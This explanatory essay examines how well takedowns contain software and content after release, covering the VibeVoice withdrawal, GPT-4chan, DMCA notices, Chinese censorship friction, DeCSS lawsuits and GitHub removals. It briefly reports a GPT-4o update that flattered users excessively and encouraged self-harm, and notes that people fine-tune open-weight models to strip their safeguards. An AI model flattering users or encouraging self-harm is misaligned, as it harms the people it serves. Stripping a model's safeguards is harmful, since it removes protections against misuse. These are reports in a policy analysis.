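# Lessons from efforts to contain software and digital content after public release

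## What does it mean to contain something already published?

Containment after release means trying to limit the spread or use of digital material that the public can already get. Film studios have tried it with a program that unlocks DVDs, software companies with leaked source code, and online platforms with images of abuse. More recently, AI developers and the sites that host their models have faced the same problem.

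On 25 August 2025, Microsoft published VibeVoice-TTS, a speech model that turns a script into up to 90 minutes of conversation between as many as four voices. It can imitate a real person's voice from a short recording. On 5 September, Microsoft said on the project page, *VibeVoice* (2025), that it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent" and had removed the text-to-speech code. It also removed the larger of the model's two versions. *VibeVoice-TTS*, a copy of Microsoft's documentation, marks the larger version's download as "Disabled" but still links to the smaller one.

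In the same few days, a user of Hugging Face, a large site for sharing AI models, re-uploaded the big model under a different account. AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice*, a self-described mirror, still offers the full 17.6-gigabyte model, along with the deleted code, which volunteers had preserved. Microsoft had deleted its own copy but had no way to delete other people's.

### Why nobody can recall a file

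A car maker can recall a faulty car because each car is one object, and the owner has to hand it over for repair. A download is a complete duplicate. It usually runs without contacting the site it came from, and a copy of the copy works as well as the first. When the original host deletes the file, the versions on laptops, in backups and on other servers carry on as before, and the publisher seldom has a list of who holds them. (Software that needs its maker's server to run is an exception, since the maker can turn off the server.)

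Some of these duplicates are mirrors, which are unchanged copies on another site, such as the copy of the model on AEmotion Studio's page. Others are forks, which are copies of a software project that the new owner can change and develop separately. Making a fork takes one click on code-sharing sites, and the volunteers who kept Microsoft's speech code did so in a fork.

### What a campaign can act on, and how to judge it

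Anyone trying to contain published material can target the source copies, the access channels, or the people involved. Source copies are the stored files themselves. If a host deletes one, that copy is gone, but any others remain. Access channels are the sites, search engines, link pages and apps through which people reach a source copy. If a search engine drops a link, the file stays where it was, but someone who does not know the address may never find it. The people involved are those who upload, distribute or use the material. A rights holder can sue them, and a host can close their accounts.

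A single measure often affects more than one of these. Hugging Face, for example, stores model files and lets people search for them, so removing a model from the site removes both a source copy and an access channel.

Success is harder to define than the target, because it can mean reducing availability, use, or harm. Availability is how many working copies exist and how hard they are to find. Use is how many people run the software or watch the content, and how often. Availability is generally the easiest to measure, since a researcher can count working links. Use and harm are much harder to measure for AI models, because people run the models on their own machines, where the developer can't observe them.

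GPT-4chan shows how much these results can differ. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a language model on posts from 4chan, an anonymous message board with a reputation for abuse, and used it to run bots that posted there around 15,000 times. By Kilcher's count, that was more than a tenth of all posts on the board's "politically incorrect" section that day, according to *AI trained on 4chan becomes hate*. He then put the model on Hugging Face, where people quickly downloaded and mirrored it. The site first removed the widget for trying the model in a browser and then blocked downloads indefinitely, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4chan the worst AI ever*. By then, over 1,000 users had downloaded it, according to AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber’s language model prank*.

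The model was therefore no longer available from its main host. The download count does not show how many people kept using it. The best-documented harm, the flood of posts, came from Kilcher's own bots before the release, so no takedown could have prevented it. In the discussion on the model's page, *ykilcher/gpt-4chan*, Kilcher asked a critic to name one concrete harm from access to the model that older models, or a simple list of swear words, could not also cause. He had an obvious interest in the answer, but the question is fair. If people can get the same result from another tool, closing the first one may produce only displacement, in which the activity moves without a matching fall in the total.

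Deleting a published model can reduce its use without reducing harm. Suppose 10,000 people use a voice-cloning model, 50 of them for fraud, and the host deletes it. Nine thousand harmless users lose interest, while all 50 fraudsters find a mirror. Use falls by 90 per cent with no reduction in fraud. But if most of the abuse comes from people who would not bother to look for a mirror, a single deletion might stop much of it.

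### Casual and determined users

How well containment works depends greatly on who the users are. Casual users will use something if it is easy, but otherwise give up or turn elsewhere. Determined users value it enough to work around obstacles. Most people fall somewhere between the two, and may be willing to search for ten minutes but not to learn a programming language. The same person may also be casual about one thing and determined about another.

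Friction is the extra time, money, skill or risk that an obstacle adds without making something impossible to get or use. Why friction would reduce use when anyone can get around it needs a separate explanation.

Whether a user is casual or determined doesn't show whether they mean harm. A teenager who clones a teacher's voice as a cruel joke, because the tool was one click away, is a casual user with malicious intent. AEmotion Studio went to the trouble of hosting a mirror of VibeVoice, but says it did so to let its own software, MAESTRO, fetch every version from one place.

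Once one person has rebuilt the download page, everyone else can again get the material with little effort. A handful of determined users may therefore make a containment campaign fail with casual ones, and how easy their mirrors are to find matters at least as much as whether the mirrors exist.

### The takedown notice

Much of the record on containment comes from disputes under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. Section 512 of the act sets up the takedown notice, a formal demand that a host remove material.

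Under the takedown procedure described in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*, a copyright owner writes to the company that stores the material, identifies the work, and gives enough information to locate the offending copy. The owner or an agent signs the notice and declares under penalty of perjury that the signer has authority to act. The company must then remove the material "expeditiously" and tell the user who posted it. A user who thinks the removal was a mistake can send a counter-notice, also under penalty of perjury. The company must then restore the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the owner reports having sued the user.

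No company has to comply with a takedown notice, but one that does, and meets the other conditions, keeps a legal "safe harbour" that protects it from paying damages for its users' infringements. The *DMCA Takedown Policy* of GitHub, a code-sharing site, puts those damages at up to $150,000 for a single claim.

The takedown procedure covers access channels as well as source copies, because copyright owners can also send notices to search engines and link services. Companies that want the safe harbour must also have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers, and a copyright owner can obtain a subpoena to learn who posted something.

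The weak point of notice and takedown is that each notice covers only particular copies. The U.S. Copyright Office warns owners that their work may turn up again because someone has posted "a different instance" of it. GitHub also does not automatically disable a project's forks when it disables the original, on the grounds that they belong to other users, who may have altered them heavily or may have a legal right to them. The copyright owner has to check the forks and list them in the notice.

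Broader takedown requests can also remove legitimate material. After the source code of Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, leaked in 2026, the company's takedown notices temporarily disabled 8,100 repositories (project folders on GitHub). Many were legitimate forks of code that Anthropic had made public. Within hours, the company cut the request to one repository and 96 forks, according to *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*.

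A DMCA notice must also allege copyright infringement, even if the developer's real concern is misuse. Microsoft released VibeVoice under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and redistribute the material. AEmotion Studio maintains that the licence still covers the weights Microsoft withdrew. The uploader of another copy, *VibeVoice 7B*, invites any rights holder who reads the licence differently to send Hugging Face a DMCA complaint. If the uploaders are right, Microsoft has no infringement to allege, even if someone misuses the model. A host can still remove a file under its own rules, as Hugging Face did with GPT-4chan, but the developer doesn't control that decision.

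### The anti-circumvention rule

Section 1201 of the same Act deals with digital locks, such as the encryption on DVDs. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 of Title 17* (2026) distinguishes locks that control access to a work from locks that control copying, and notes that DVD encryption does both. The law forbids breaking an access lock. It also forbids "trafficking", which covers making, offering or supplying tools designed primarily to break either kind of lock.

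The ban on tools is the part that matters for containment. A takedown notice concerns a copy of somebody's work, but a program can be banned under section 1201 even if its author wrote all of it and it contains no part of any film.

The statute has permanent exemptions for purposes such as encryption research and security testing, and every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary ones. The temporary exemptions allow people to break a lock but cannot authorise anyone to distribute the tool for doing so. A person may therefore have permission to unlock a disc and still have trouble finding someone who may lawfully supply the program. Code can also count as speech, which raises a separate legal question about how far a court can go in suppressing such a program.

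### What changes with AI models

An open-weight model is an AI model with weights that anyone can download. Weights are the learned numbers that determine the model's output. Many people call such models open source, but their developers often don't release the training data and code. VibeVoice and GPT-4chan were open-weight models.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it ran on its own servers. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could make that model much less accessible by no longer offering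 it, but it could not switch off the copies people already had or see how they were using them. Users can also trivially disable any filter that a developer supplies with the weights.

People also fine-tune the models they download (train them further on examples of their own), merge them with other models or compress them, and then share the results. Each derivative model is a new file, often with a new name and owner, and deleting the original does not remove it. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. A developer who wanted to contain a badly misused model would also have to deal with all of its derivatives, some of which may be the versions causing the harm.

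Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) nevertheless see some value in removal. Their *International AI Safety Report 2026*, produced with help from over 100 experts, accepts that nobody can roll back every existing copy of a released model. But hosts such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take models down. They argue that this makes copies difficult for some people to find and provides "a significant barrier to many casual malicious users", although motivated actors can still get the model if somebody has stored it or uploaded it elsewhere.

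The claim is plausible, and it matters because Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. But the evidence they cite for it is thin. Their only reference is the Hugging Face page for GPT-4chan, which documents a removal but doesn't measure how many would-be abusers gave up because of it.

The barrier is significant only if a fair share of the people who would misuse a model would put little effort into it and have no equally good substitute. The remaining copies must also be noticeably harder to find than the original was. VibeVoice does badly on this last condition because the mirror of the large model is on Hugging Face, the same site where Microsoft withdrew the original from its own account.

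## How can an obstacle that anyone can get round still reduce use?

Finding the mirror of VibeVoice takes a search on Hugging Face and a few minutes of reading. A simple model of the effort involved shows which users such a small delay would deter.

### The cost model

Suppose a tool is worth *v* to someone, and the time, skill, risk and money needed to get and use it add up to *c*. The person uses the tool if *v* is greater than *c*. An obstacle adds friction, *f*, so the person now uses it only if *v* is greater than *c + f*. The obstacle therefore stops only the people whose *v* lies between *c* and *c + f*, because those below that range weren't using the tool anyway and those above it carry on.

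Suppose a takedown raises the time needed to set up a voice cloner from 5 minutes to 25. Someone willing to spend 15 minutes will now give up, but someone willing to spend a weekend will still set it up. The size of the effect depends on how many people there are whose limit is between 5 and 25 minutes, so the same increase could drive away most of one tool's users and few of another's.

People are more likely to switch tools when a close substitute exists, and even a keen user may do so if the first tool becomes slightly harder to get. It also matters how often people face the obstacle. A blocked website is a nuisance on every visit, but a person who spends an hour finding a copy of a model can then use it for years. That hour deters only people who expect the model to be worth less than an hour of their time over that whole period. People who downloaded the model before the takedown don't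 have to search for it at all.

The same reasoning can put rough numbers on the gap between use and harm. To take an invented example, suppose 10,000 people would like to use a tool, of whom 9,900 are casual and 100 are determined. Friction stops 60 per cent of the casual users and 5 per cent of the determined ones, which is 5,940 people plus 5. Use falls by 59 per cent. Now suppose each casual user does one unit of harm and each determined user does 1,000. Total harm starts at 109,900 units and falls by 10,940, or about 10 per cent. The result changes a great deal with the assumption about determined users:

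| Harm done by one determined user, compared with one casual user | Fall in use | Fall in harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same | 59% | 59% |
| 10 times | 59% | 55% |
| 100 times | 59% | 32% |
| 1,000 times | 59% | 10% |

In the last row, determined users do 91 per cent of the harm. Stopping all casual users, instead of 60 per cent, would cut total harm by only about 14 per cent. Stopping 20 per cent of determined users, instead of 5 per cent, would cut it by about 24 per cent.

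### Porous censorship in China

Some of the best evidence on obstacles that people can get round comes from internet censorship in China. The political scientist Margaret Roberts (2017), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, divides the government's methods into fear, friction and flooding. Fear means threatening punishment so that people censor themselves, and the authorities aim it mostly at journalists, activists and others with a large audience. Friction includes blocking websites and deleting social media posts. Flooding means publishing so much distracting material that people are less likely to notice other material. Roberts and two co-authors estimated that government workers publish about 448 million distracting social media posts a year.

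Ordinary citizens mostly encounter friction and flooding. The standard example of friction is the Great Firewall, which blocks selected foreign websites. Roberts calls its effect a "tax on information". Anyone can get past it with a virtual private network (VPN), a service that routes traffic through a computer elsewhere, yet only around 3 to 5 per cent of urban residents said in surveys that they used one. Twitter was blocked in mainland China but not in Hong Kong, and about as many people regularly posted on it from each, although the mainland had around 100 times as many people online.

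When researchers asked people who knew about VPNs why they did not use one, many said they had no reason to, did not know how, or found it too much trouble. Very few mentioned fear. Those who got past the Firewall tended to be younger, richer, better educated and more interested in politics. In an interview with Henry Farrell, *China is weaponizing online distraction*, Roberts attributed the effect to impatience: if one source is slightly easier to reach than another, most people will read the easier one.

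These comparisons can't fully separate the effect of the obstacle from a lack of interest. A Chinese internet user may ignore Twitter because it is blocked, or because their friends are all on Weibo, a domestic equivalent. An online summary of Roberts's book *Censored*, which Roberts reviewed in draft, describes a cleaner test. Fewer moderators work at weekends, so sensitive posts stay up longer, and online discussion of sensitive events lasts longer when the events happen at a weekend. Public interest in an event presumably doesn't depend on how many moderators are working, so the slower deletion probably explains the difference.

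### What happened when researchers removed the obstacle

In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) tested the effect of removing the obstacle by giving students a way past China's Great Firewall. They recruited 1,807 students at two universities in Beijing and excluded the 331 who already used a circumvention tool. They randomly assigned about two-thirds of the remaining 1,476 to receive a free 18-month subscription to one of the best tools on the market. The tool normally cost $25 a month, took less than a minute to set up, and ran by default after that.

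Among students who received only a free subscription to the circumvention tool, just 55 per cent activated it, despite repeated reminders. The delivery method probably does not explain this, because 86 per cent of the students who won a subscription to a Chinese video service, sent out in the same way, activated it within a week. About a quarter of the students who activated the circumvention tool did not go on to use it actively, so roughly two in five of those offered free access became active users.

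Those active users spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, mainly ones like Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. But fewer than 5 per cent of them regularly visited foreign news sites, and that share did not grow over the following months. Removing the obstacle let students reach what they already wanted, and most did not want foreign news.

Chen and Yang had also tried to raise demand. For four months they sent some of the students newsletters about foreign news outlets, followed by four quizzes that paid $2.50 for a correct answer. Students could find each answer on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. The newsletters alone had little effect, but the quizzes got students reading. After the payments stopped, students with both the free tool and the encouragement still spent more time on the site, by an average of 3.4 minutes a week across the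 whole group. At the end of the experiment, about 23 per cent of this group paid to renew their access.

In the cost model, the free subscription lowered *c*, while the quizzes raised *v* by showing students what they had been missing. For foreign news, *v* had been so low that cost made little difference. An obstacle can therefore get too much credit for low use. If few people look for a model after a takedown, the reason may be that few wanted it in the first place. The second finding is less encouraging for anyone who withdraws a popular tool, because its users already know what it is worth to them.

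### When an obstacle draws attention

In her testimony, Roberts described a case in which far more people than usual were prepared to get past the Firewall. On 29 September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram. Roberts and William Hobbs studied posts tagged with a location in mainland China and found that the average number of people posting them each day fell from 6,368 to 3,376.

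The block had therefore cut use by nearly half, but the remaining users were now using VPNs, which few people in China had used before. One VPN app rose from 1,229th to sixth place among iPhone downloads in one day. A VPN opens every blocked site, so Facebook and Twitter downloads also peaked, and new Twitter accounts from the mainland rose by more than 600 per cent. People who tag their location may not be typical, but app rankings and visits to blocked Wikipedia pages moved in the same direction.

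Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. Most of these users wanted to keep up a habit, not to protest against censorship. Once they had a VPN for Instagram, they could reach other blocked sites with almost no extra effort. Something similar could happen with AI models if a takedown leads people to mirrors and they go back there for other things.

Hobbs and Roberts expect the effect to be strongest when a block is sudden, when people can't easily replace what they have lost, and when they run little risk of punishment for getting round it. The government had instead slowed Google down for years before blocking it outright in 2014. Hobbs and Roberts suggest that this may have weaned users off it without giving them a pressing reason to get a VPN.

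The Streisand effect is a different kind of backfire, in which an attempt to suppress something makes more people seek it out. *The Streisand Effect and Censorship Backfire* (Jansen and Martin, 2015) recounts the case that gave the effect its name. In February 2003, the singer Barbra Streisand sued a photographer for $50 million because a picture of her house appeared in an online archive of the California coast. Before the lawsuit, the picture had six downloads, two of them by her lawyers. Within a month of the publicity, it had more than 420,000. The blogger Mike Masnick coined the term two years later. The Instagram block had no such effect, since Instagram itself lost users.

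In the cost model, a Streisand effect raises *v*, or brings in people who had never heard of the thing. *Exploring the Streisand Effect*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives several reasons: people find fights over censorship interesting, they may take an attempt to censor material as a sign that it is worth having, and some seek it out because the attempt offends them. In an experiment described in the summary of *Censored*, people who saw a simulated block page for an article were more likely to keep trying to read about the topic. In a separate comparison of similar social media posts, people whose posts censors had removed were more likely to go on writing about the same subject.

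Trying to suppress content can also increase the number of copies. When the US government pressed internet companies to cut off WikiLeaks in 2010, activists set up hundreds of mirrors in response, according to Jansen and Martin. News coverage can also publicize the material, and it appears to have increased piracy after one pirate site was shut down.

Still, the famous cases of censorship backfiring are a poor guide to how often it does. Jansen and Martin point out that studying only the backfires leaves no control group, and that the most successful censorship goes unnoticed. *Exploring the Streisand Effect* notes that almost none of the vast number of takedown requests sent to Google cause significant backlash, and suggests that backfires big enough to reach the national news are probably very rare.

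Attempts at suppression may backfire more often on a small scale, and these cases could matter more for a harmful tool. The essay gives the example of a diving company that sued the owners of a scuba forum over claims that its equipment was unsafe. The national press seems to have ignored the lawsuit, but the news spread widely among divers, who were the company's customers. A takedown that only the users of one message board hear about could be just as counterproductive if those users are the people most likely to abuse the model.

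Obstacles are thus most likely to draw attention when they are sudden and visible and take away something people already use, and least likely to when people don't notice them or can easily find a substitute. Only half of the Chinese internet users in a survey that Roberts cites knew that the Great Firewall existed, and people who run into censorship often take it for a technical fault. Users may likewise not notice when a search engine ranks a file lower. A developer can seldom withdraw a popular model without people noticing. Microsoft's notice about VibeVoice, for example, was on the page where anyone looking for the tool would see it.

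Demand can also rise while the obstacle stays the same. Roberts reports that many more people used VPNs in the days after a 2015 explosion in Tianjin. Chang, Hobbs and Roberts (2022), in *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China*, link the pandemic to a similar increase. Roberts called this the "Achilles heel of friction" at a Stanford talk, according to Stanford APARC's *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*.

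### People who are already looking

Friction may do less to deter the abuse of an AI model than the Chinese evidence suggests. Most people behind the Firewall were not trying to read foreign news. Someone looking for a tool to make fake nude images of a classmate has shown some interest by searching, so that person's *v* is likely to be higher, though it may still be too low to outweigh much inconvenience.

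Chen and Yang's randomised groups excluded the students who most resemble such a person. These 331 existing users had already found and paid for a circumvention tool, and before the experiment they were willing to pay 70 per cent more for access than the other students. Existing users made up 22 per cent of the students recruited at the more prestigious of the two universities.

Searches for child sexual abuse material fell by 67 per cent after Google and Microsoft introduced new controls on them in 2013, according to research by Chad Steel of George Mason University that The Independent reported. The companies had not removed the material from the internet, so the fall suggests that friction can also affect people who have already tried to find illegal material. But Steel warned that some people were still using unfiltered search engines hosted in countries such as Russia. The fall in searches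 also doesn't show how much less material people found, since they may have had other ways to reach it.

A later trial on the pornography site Pornhub gives some idea of how persistent such searchers are. The site showed people who searched for abuse material a warning and a chatbot that could direct them to a service that helps people stop. *reThink Chatbot*, a presentation of the trial's evaluation, reports that the site displayed the warning 2.8 million times. Most sessions contained only one such search, and in most of them the user stopped after seeing the warning. The effect weakened over time.

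So even among people looking for something seriously harmful, many do not try very hard. The result applies only partly to takedowns because a warning, unlike a missing file, can also frighten or shame people or make them think again. The evaluators also measured behaviour on only one site and could not track people who went elsewhere.

The Instagram block may be a better guide to what happens when people lose something they already like than VPN use among the general public. It stopped a little under half of the users in the sample, whereas the Firewall kept around 95 per cent of urban residents from using a VPN. However, Instagram was unusually hard to replace because people's friends and followers were there. A model with several close substitutes might lose more of its users after a takedown, although many would switch to a substitute.

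The falls in Instagram users and in searches for abuse material are both fairly close to the 60 per cent assumed for casual users in the worked example. None of these studies gives a comparable figure for the most determined users, the figure a developer would need most if those users do most of the harm.

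## Did the lawsuits over DeCSS stop people copying DVDs?

In 2000 a US court ordered a hacker magazine to stop distributing DeCSS, a small program that unlocked DVDs. The magazine took the program down, but hundreds of other sites carried it, and within a few years several free programs did the same job. The film studios had much more success against companies that openly sold DVD-copying software. Nobody measured how much either effort reduced copying.

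### The lock and the program

A digital copy of a film is as good as the original, so the studios would not release films on DVD until they had some protection against copying. In 1996 they adopted the Content Scramble System (CSS), which encrypts the film on the disc. Decrypting it requires keys from both the disc and the player. Manufacturers paid only an administrative fee of about $9,200 for the player keys, but they had to keep the keys secret and build players that did not let people copy films.

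Every licensed player therefore had the keys inside it. In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, and two people he had met online worked out how one player operated and extracted what they needed to unlock DVDs. Johansen put the resulting program, DeCSS, on his website. It saved an unlocked copy of a DVD's film to the user's hard drive.

Johansen said he wanted to watch DVDs on Linux, a free operating system that then had no licensed player. But DeCSS ran on Windows, and people could copy an unlocked film like any other file. The trial judge did not believe that Linux was the only motive. The appeals court, however, wrote that the record suggested Johansen was trying to develop a Linux player.

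Copying a film was still slow. The trial ruling in *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes*, from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, describes how the studios' expert did it. Downloading DeCSS took seconds, and unlocking *Sleepless in Seattle* took 20 to 45 minutes. An unlocked film was 4.3 gigabytes or more, which was awkward to send or store in 2000. A second free program could shrink it to fit on a blank CD, but the expert then spent 10 to 20 hours matching the sound to the picture. Swapping the film online for a copy of *The Matrix* took about six more hours.

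DeCSS let people break a DVD's encryption without special skill, but most of the other obstacles to copying remained. Few casual users would have worked through them to avoid renting a film. Those obstacles were bound to shrink as home connections got faster and software improved, whatever the courts did about DeCSS.

### The case against 2600

The studios' trade body, the Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA), learned of DeCSS in October 1999, and the industry sent letters telling website operators to remove it. The letters had "only partial success", according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), and eight studios sued in January 2000.

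The studios' main target was Eric Corley, who published *2600: The Hacker Quarterly*. He had posted DeCSS on the magazine's website in November, at the end of an article about it, because he thought a journalist had to show the evidence. The studios relied on the anti-circumvention rule, so they did not need to show that Corley had copied a film.

On 20 January, Judge Lewis Kaplan issued a preliminary injunction that barred Corley from posting DeCSS until the trial. The studios also asked for a ban on links to other sites that had it, but Kaplan refused to consider the request that day because they had left it out of their written motion. Corley deleted the program from his site but kept adding links to other sites that had it. His site urged readers to "take a stand and mirror these files", and by July its list had grown to nearly 500 links.

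The list was less useful than its length suggests. Smith (2000) reported in *Notice of Motion for Leave to Submit Brief Amicus Curiae*, a brief supporting Corley, that at least 74 of the links were dead by May. One working mirror had received 343 visits from the magazine's page in under three months, or about four a day. Smith inferred that a ban on links would keep thousands of people from finding the mirrors and the political statements on them. Smith meant this as an objection, but the studios wanted the ban because it would make the mirrors harder to find.

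In August 2000 the plaintiffs won a final order that barred Corley from posting DeCSS and from knowingly linking to it "for the purpose of disseminating" it. The appeals court upheld the order in November 2001, and both courts rejected Corley's free-speech defence. Meanwhile, his magazine listed the addresses of mirror sites without linking to them, according to Openlaw's *DeCSS*, a page from a Harvard project that sided with the defence. Readers had to copy an address into the browser instead of clicking on it. Openlaw also pointed out that anyone looking for DeCSS could find addresses in the plaintiffs' own court filings.

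Corley's lawyers had argued that an injunction would be futile because DeCSS was already all over the internet. Kaplan admitted in his ruling that this possibility "troubled" him. He replied that if the argument worked, anyone facing an injunction could defeat it by getting other people to break the law too. He also thought that each extra day the program stayed on a busy website, someone who did not yet have it might get it. That is a reasonable claim about casual users, but he had no figures for how many people would have failed to find another copy.

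Another passage of the ruling makes the barn-door argument look stronger. Kaplan contrasted an outbreak from a poisoned well, which ends when the well is closed, with a disease that people pass to one another, where finding the first source does little to help. He likened DeCSS to the second, because everyone who received it could pass on a perfect copy. He saw this as a reason to let the law restrict such programs, since nobody could control copying once they had spread. But DeCSS had already spread when the studios sued, so by his comparison, closing one website could only slow its spread.

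Kaplan expected the ban on links to matter most for foreign sites, which the studios might not be able to sue in the United States. Johansen's case showed that another country's courts could see the program differently. Norwegian prosecutors charged him under a law against breaking into data and sought a 90-day suspended sentence, a fine and the confiscation of computer equipment, according to CBS News' *DVD Hacker Hero Acquitted Again*. The courts acquitted him at trial in January 2003 and again on appeal that December.

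*Court of Appeal Decision in Norwegian DVD Case* (Rieber-Mohn, 2004) gives the appeal court's reasons. Johansen had bought his DVDs, and Norwegian law let him copy them for private use, partly because discs are easily damaged. The court accepted that others might use DeCSS unlawfully, but did not think this was enough to convict the person who published it, because DeCSS also had lawful uses. Prosecutors confirmed in January 2004 that they would not appeal (EDRi, *Norway*, 2004).

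### Copies made in protest

Protest against the lawsuits also gave people a reason to copy DeCSS that was unrelated to films. Protesters printed the code on T-shirts, and one version described the decryption method in haiku. Others turned the program into a prime number, which is possible because any computer file is a string of ones and zeros that can be read as one long number. An essay by Guadamuz González on the DeCSS cases mentions the shirts and a numerical version.

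David Touretzky, a computer scientist who had testified for Corley, collected many of these in an online gallery. Schoen explains that Touretzky wanted to show how absurd it was for the law to treat source code differently from other writing.

Versions of the code such as the one printed on a shirt made it very unlikely that knowledge of the method would disappear, but a casual user who wanted to copy a film needed a working Windows program. Many of the people who posted the code may not have been interested in piracy. In *Who posts DeCSS and why?*, Eschenfelder, Howard and Desai (2005) examined websites that offered it. None of the sites presented it as a piracy tool. Most gave no explanation for posting it, but many of those that did defended it as a way to play DVDs on free software. The sites could hardly have advertised it for piracy without inviting a lawsuit, so their statements are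 weak evidence of how visitors used it.

A similar protest broke out in 2007 over HD DVD and Blu-ray, the high-definition successors to the DVD. Both used a newer encryption system called AACS, and someone had published a 16-byte key that could unlock most existing discs. AACS LA, which controlled the system, demanded that several sites remove the key, including Digg, where users voted on which links should reach the front page.

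Digg began deleting the links. On 1 May, according to Princeton CITP's *Digg Users Revolt Over AACS Key*, users submitted the key faster than staff could remove it, and for a time every item on the front page linked to it. Redmond Channel Partner's *Digg.com Users Rebel Over DVD Copy-Protection Locks* (2007) reports that users posted the messages again after each deletion. That night Digg stopped deleting them, and its founder, Kevin Rose, posted the key himself.

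Digg had done almost everything likely to cause a Streisand effect. The removals were sudden and easy to see, and the site's users expected to choose what appeared there. The key was also only 16 bytes, or 32 characters, so a person could fit all of it in a headline, which nobody can do with a film or the weights of an AI model.

The reposting probably led to much less copying than the number of posts suggests, because the key is useless without a program that can decrypt discs with it. Commenters on the Princeton post also pointed out that AACS LA could use a different key on new discs, a remedy that did not depend on deleting web pages. The studios had no such easy fix for CSS, because replacing it might have made existing DVD players obsolete.

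### Keeping copying out of the shops

The studios had more success against companies. 321 Studios, a Missouri firm, sold two popular programs, DVD Copy Plus and DVD X Copy. In 2002 it asked a court to declare DVD Copy Plus lawful, and seven studios countersued. A federal judge in California ruled against the company in February 2004 and rejected its argument that owners have a right to make backup copies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *U.S. District Court Enjoins 321 Studios* (2004).

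In March a New York court also barred 321 Studios from making, selling or promoting the software and from moving its assets without permission (Stanford Center for Internet and Society, *Federal Judge Reinstates Injunction Against DVD-Copying Software Manufacturer 321 Studios*, 2004). With only crippled versions left to sell, the company ran out of money for its appeal and closed in August (Metz, *DVD XCopy Maker Shuts Doors*, 2004). The closure did not remove the software from customers' computers, and the company left some help pages online for another year.

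In September 2008 RealNetworks, an established media company, launched RealDVD, which saved DVDs to a computer's hard drive. A court stopped its sale too, after four days. About 2,700 people had bought it by then, according to *RealDVD copying software dies in $4.5-million settlement* (Fritz, 2010).

RealNetworks had a CSS licence and hoped it would make RealDVD legal. The judge found that RealDVD broke both the licence and the anti-circumvention rule (*Realnetworks, Inc. et al v. DVD Copy Control Association, Inc. et al*, 2009, Justia). In March 2010, RealNetworks announced that it had accepted a permanent ban on distributing RealDVD or any other technology for copying CSS-protected material (RealNetworks, 2010).

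The digital-rights group EFF argued that RealDVD could do the studios little new harm, because people could already copy DVDs with free programs such as HandBrake and DVD Shrink. Fritz agreed that such programs were "plentiful on the Web", but reported that the studios feared RealDVD would make it too easy to copy rented or borrowed discs. RealNetworks found 2,700 buyers in four days, which gives that fear some support because it suggests the free programs didn't satisfy everyone who wanted to copy DVDs. However, some of those buyers may have been copying already and preferred a product that looked legal.

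The rulings also affected companies that the studios had not sued. The electronics trade magazine TWICE reported that the RealDVD injunction cast doubt on the future of home video servers that copied discs, and would probably apply to other brands of copying software.

The volunteers who assembled Linux were also cautious, and many Linux distributions (ready-made versions of the system) left out the library needed to decrypt DVDs. Users had to find out that it existed and add it separately. Seltzer (2006), in *Anticircumvention, Tech Mandates, and "Trusted" Systems*, noted that Linux users still had difficulty getting licensed player software. These obstacles affected people who may only have wanted to watch a disc they had paid for.

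It was easier for the studios to keep DVD copying out of mainstream products than to suppress DeCSS itself. To suppress the code, they would have had to find every copy, including those held by people abroad and by people who wanted to be sued. Mainstream products came from identifiable businesses and organisations with assets to lose, and a few court orders were enough to make others careful. As a result, shoppers could not easily buy a DVD player with a copy button, although anyone who searched could still find a free copying program.

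### The missing measurement

No study isolates the effect of these injunctions on copying. At the 2000 trial, the studios conceded that they had no direct evidence of anyone using DeCSS to unlock a film and then sending it over the internet. They cited their expert's swap, and an MPAA investigator had downloaded between five and ten films that came from DVDs. One website listed 650 films, and many advertisements for unlocked films appeared soon after DeCSS came out. Kaplan found this enough to show a threat, but thought it would be nearly impossible to prove the studios' actual losses. In Norway, according to Rieber-Mohn, the prosecution failed to prove that anyone else had used DeCSS to copy unlawfully acquired films.

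Fewer websites offered DeCSS in the years after the ruling, although it was still widely available in 2004. The ruling may not have caused the decline, because newer programs had made DeCSS obsolete and there was less reason to post it. The number of websites also doesn't measure how many discs people copied. Home internet connections and software were improving over the same period, so copying could have increased even if the injunctions prevented a lot of it.

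The product bans are more likely to have had some effect, but probably on light users. Someone with a shelf of films to copy had good reason to find a free program and learn to use it, since they only had to do so once. The people most likely to give up were those who wanted to copy a disc or two and would have done so if their player had a copy button. Nobody knows how many of them there were.

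## What happens when code is taken down from GitHub?

Much of today's open-source software is on GitHub, where a single notice can disable thousands of copies, whereas the film studios had to pursue DeCSS across hundreds of small websites. In 2025 GitHub processed 2,661 takedown notices and removed 47,228 repositories, according to TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims*. The number of removals was a record, up from 31,151 the year before (TorrentFreak's *DMCA Notices Took Down 31,151 GitHub Projects Last Year*). Nearly half of the 2025 removals came in August and November, which suggests a few bulk complaints against projects with many forks.

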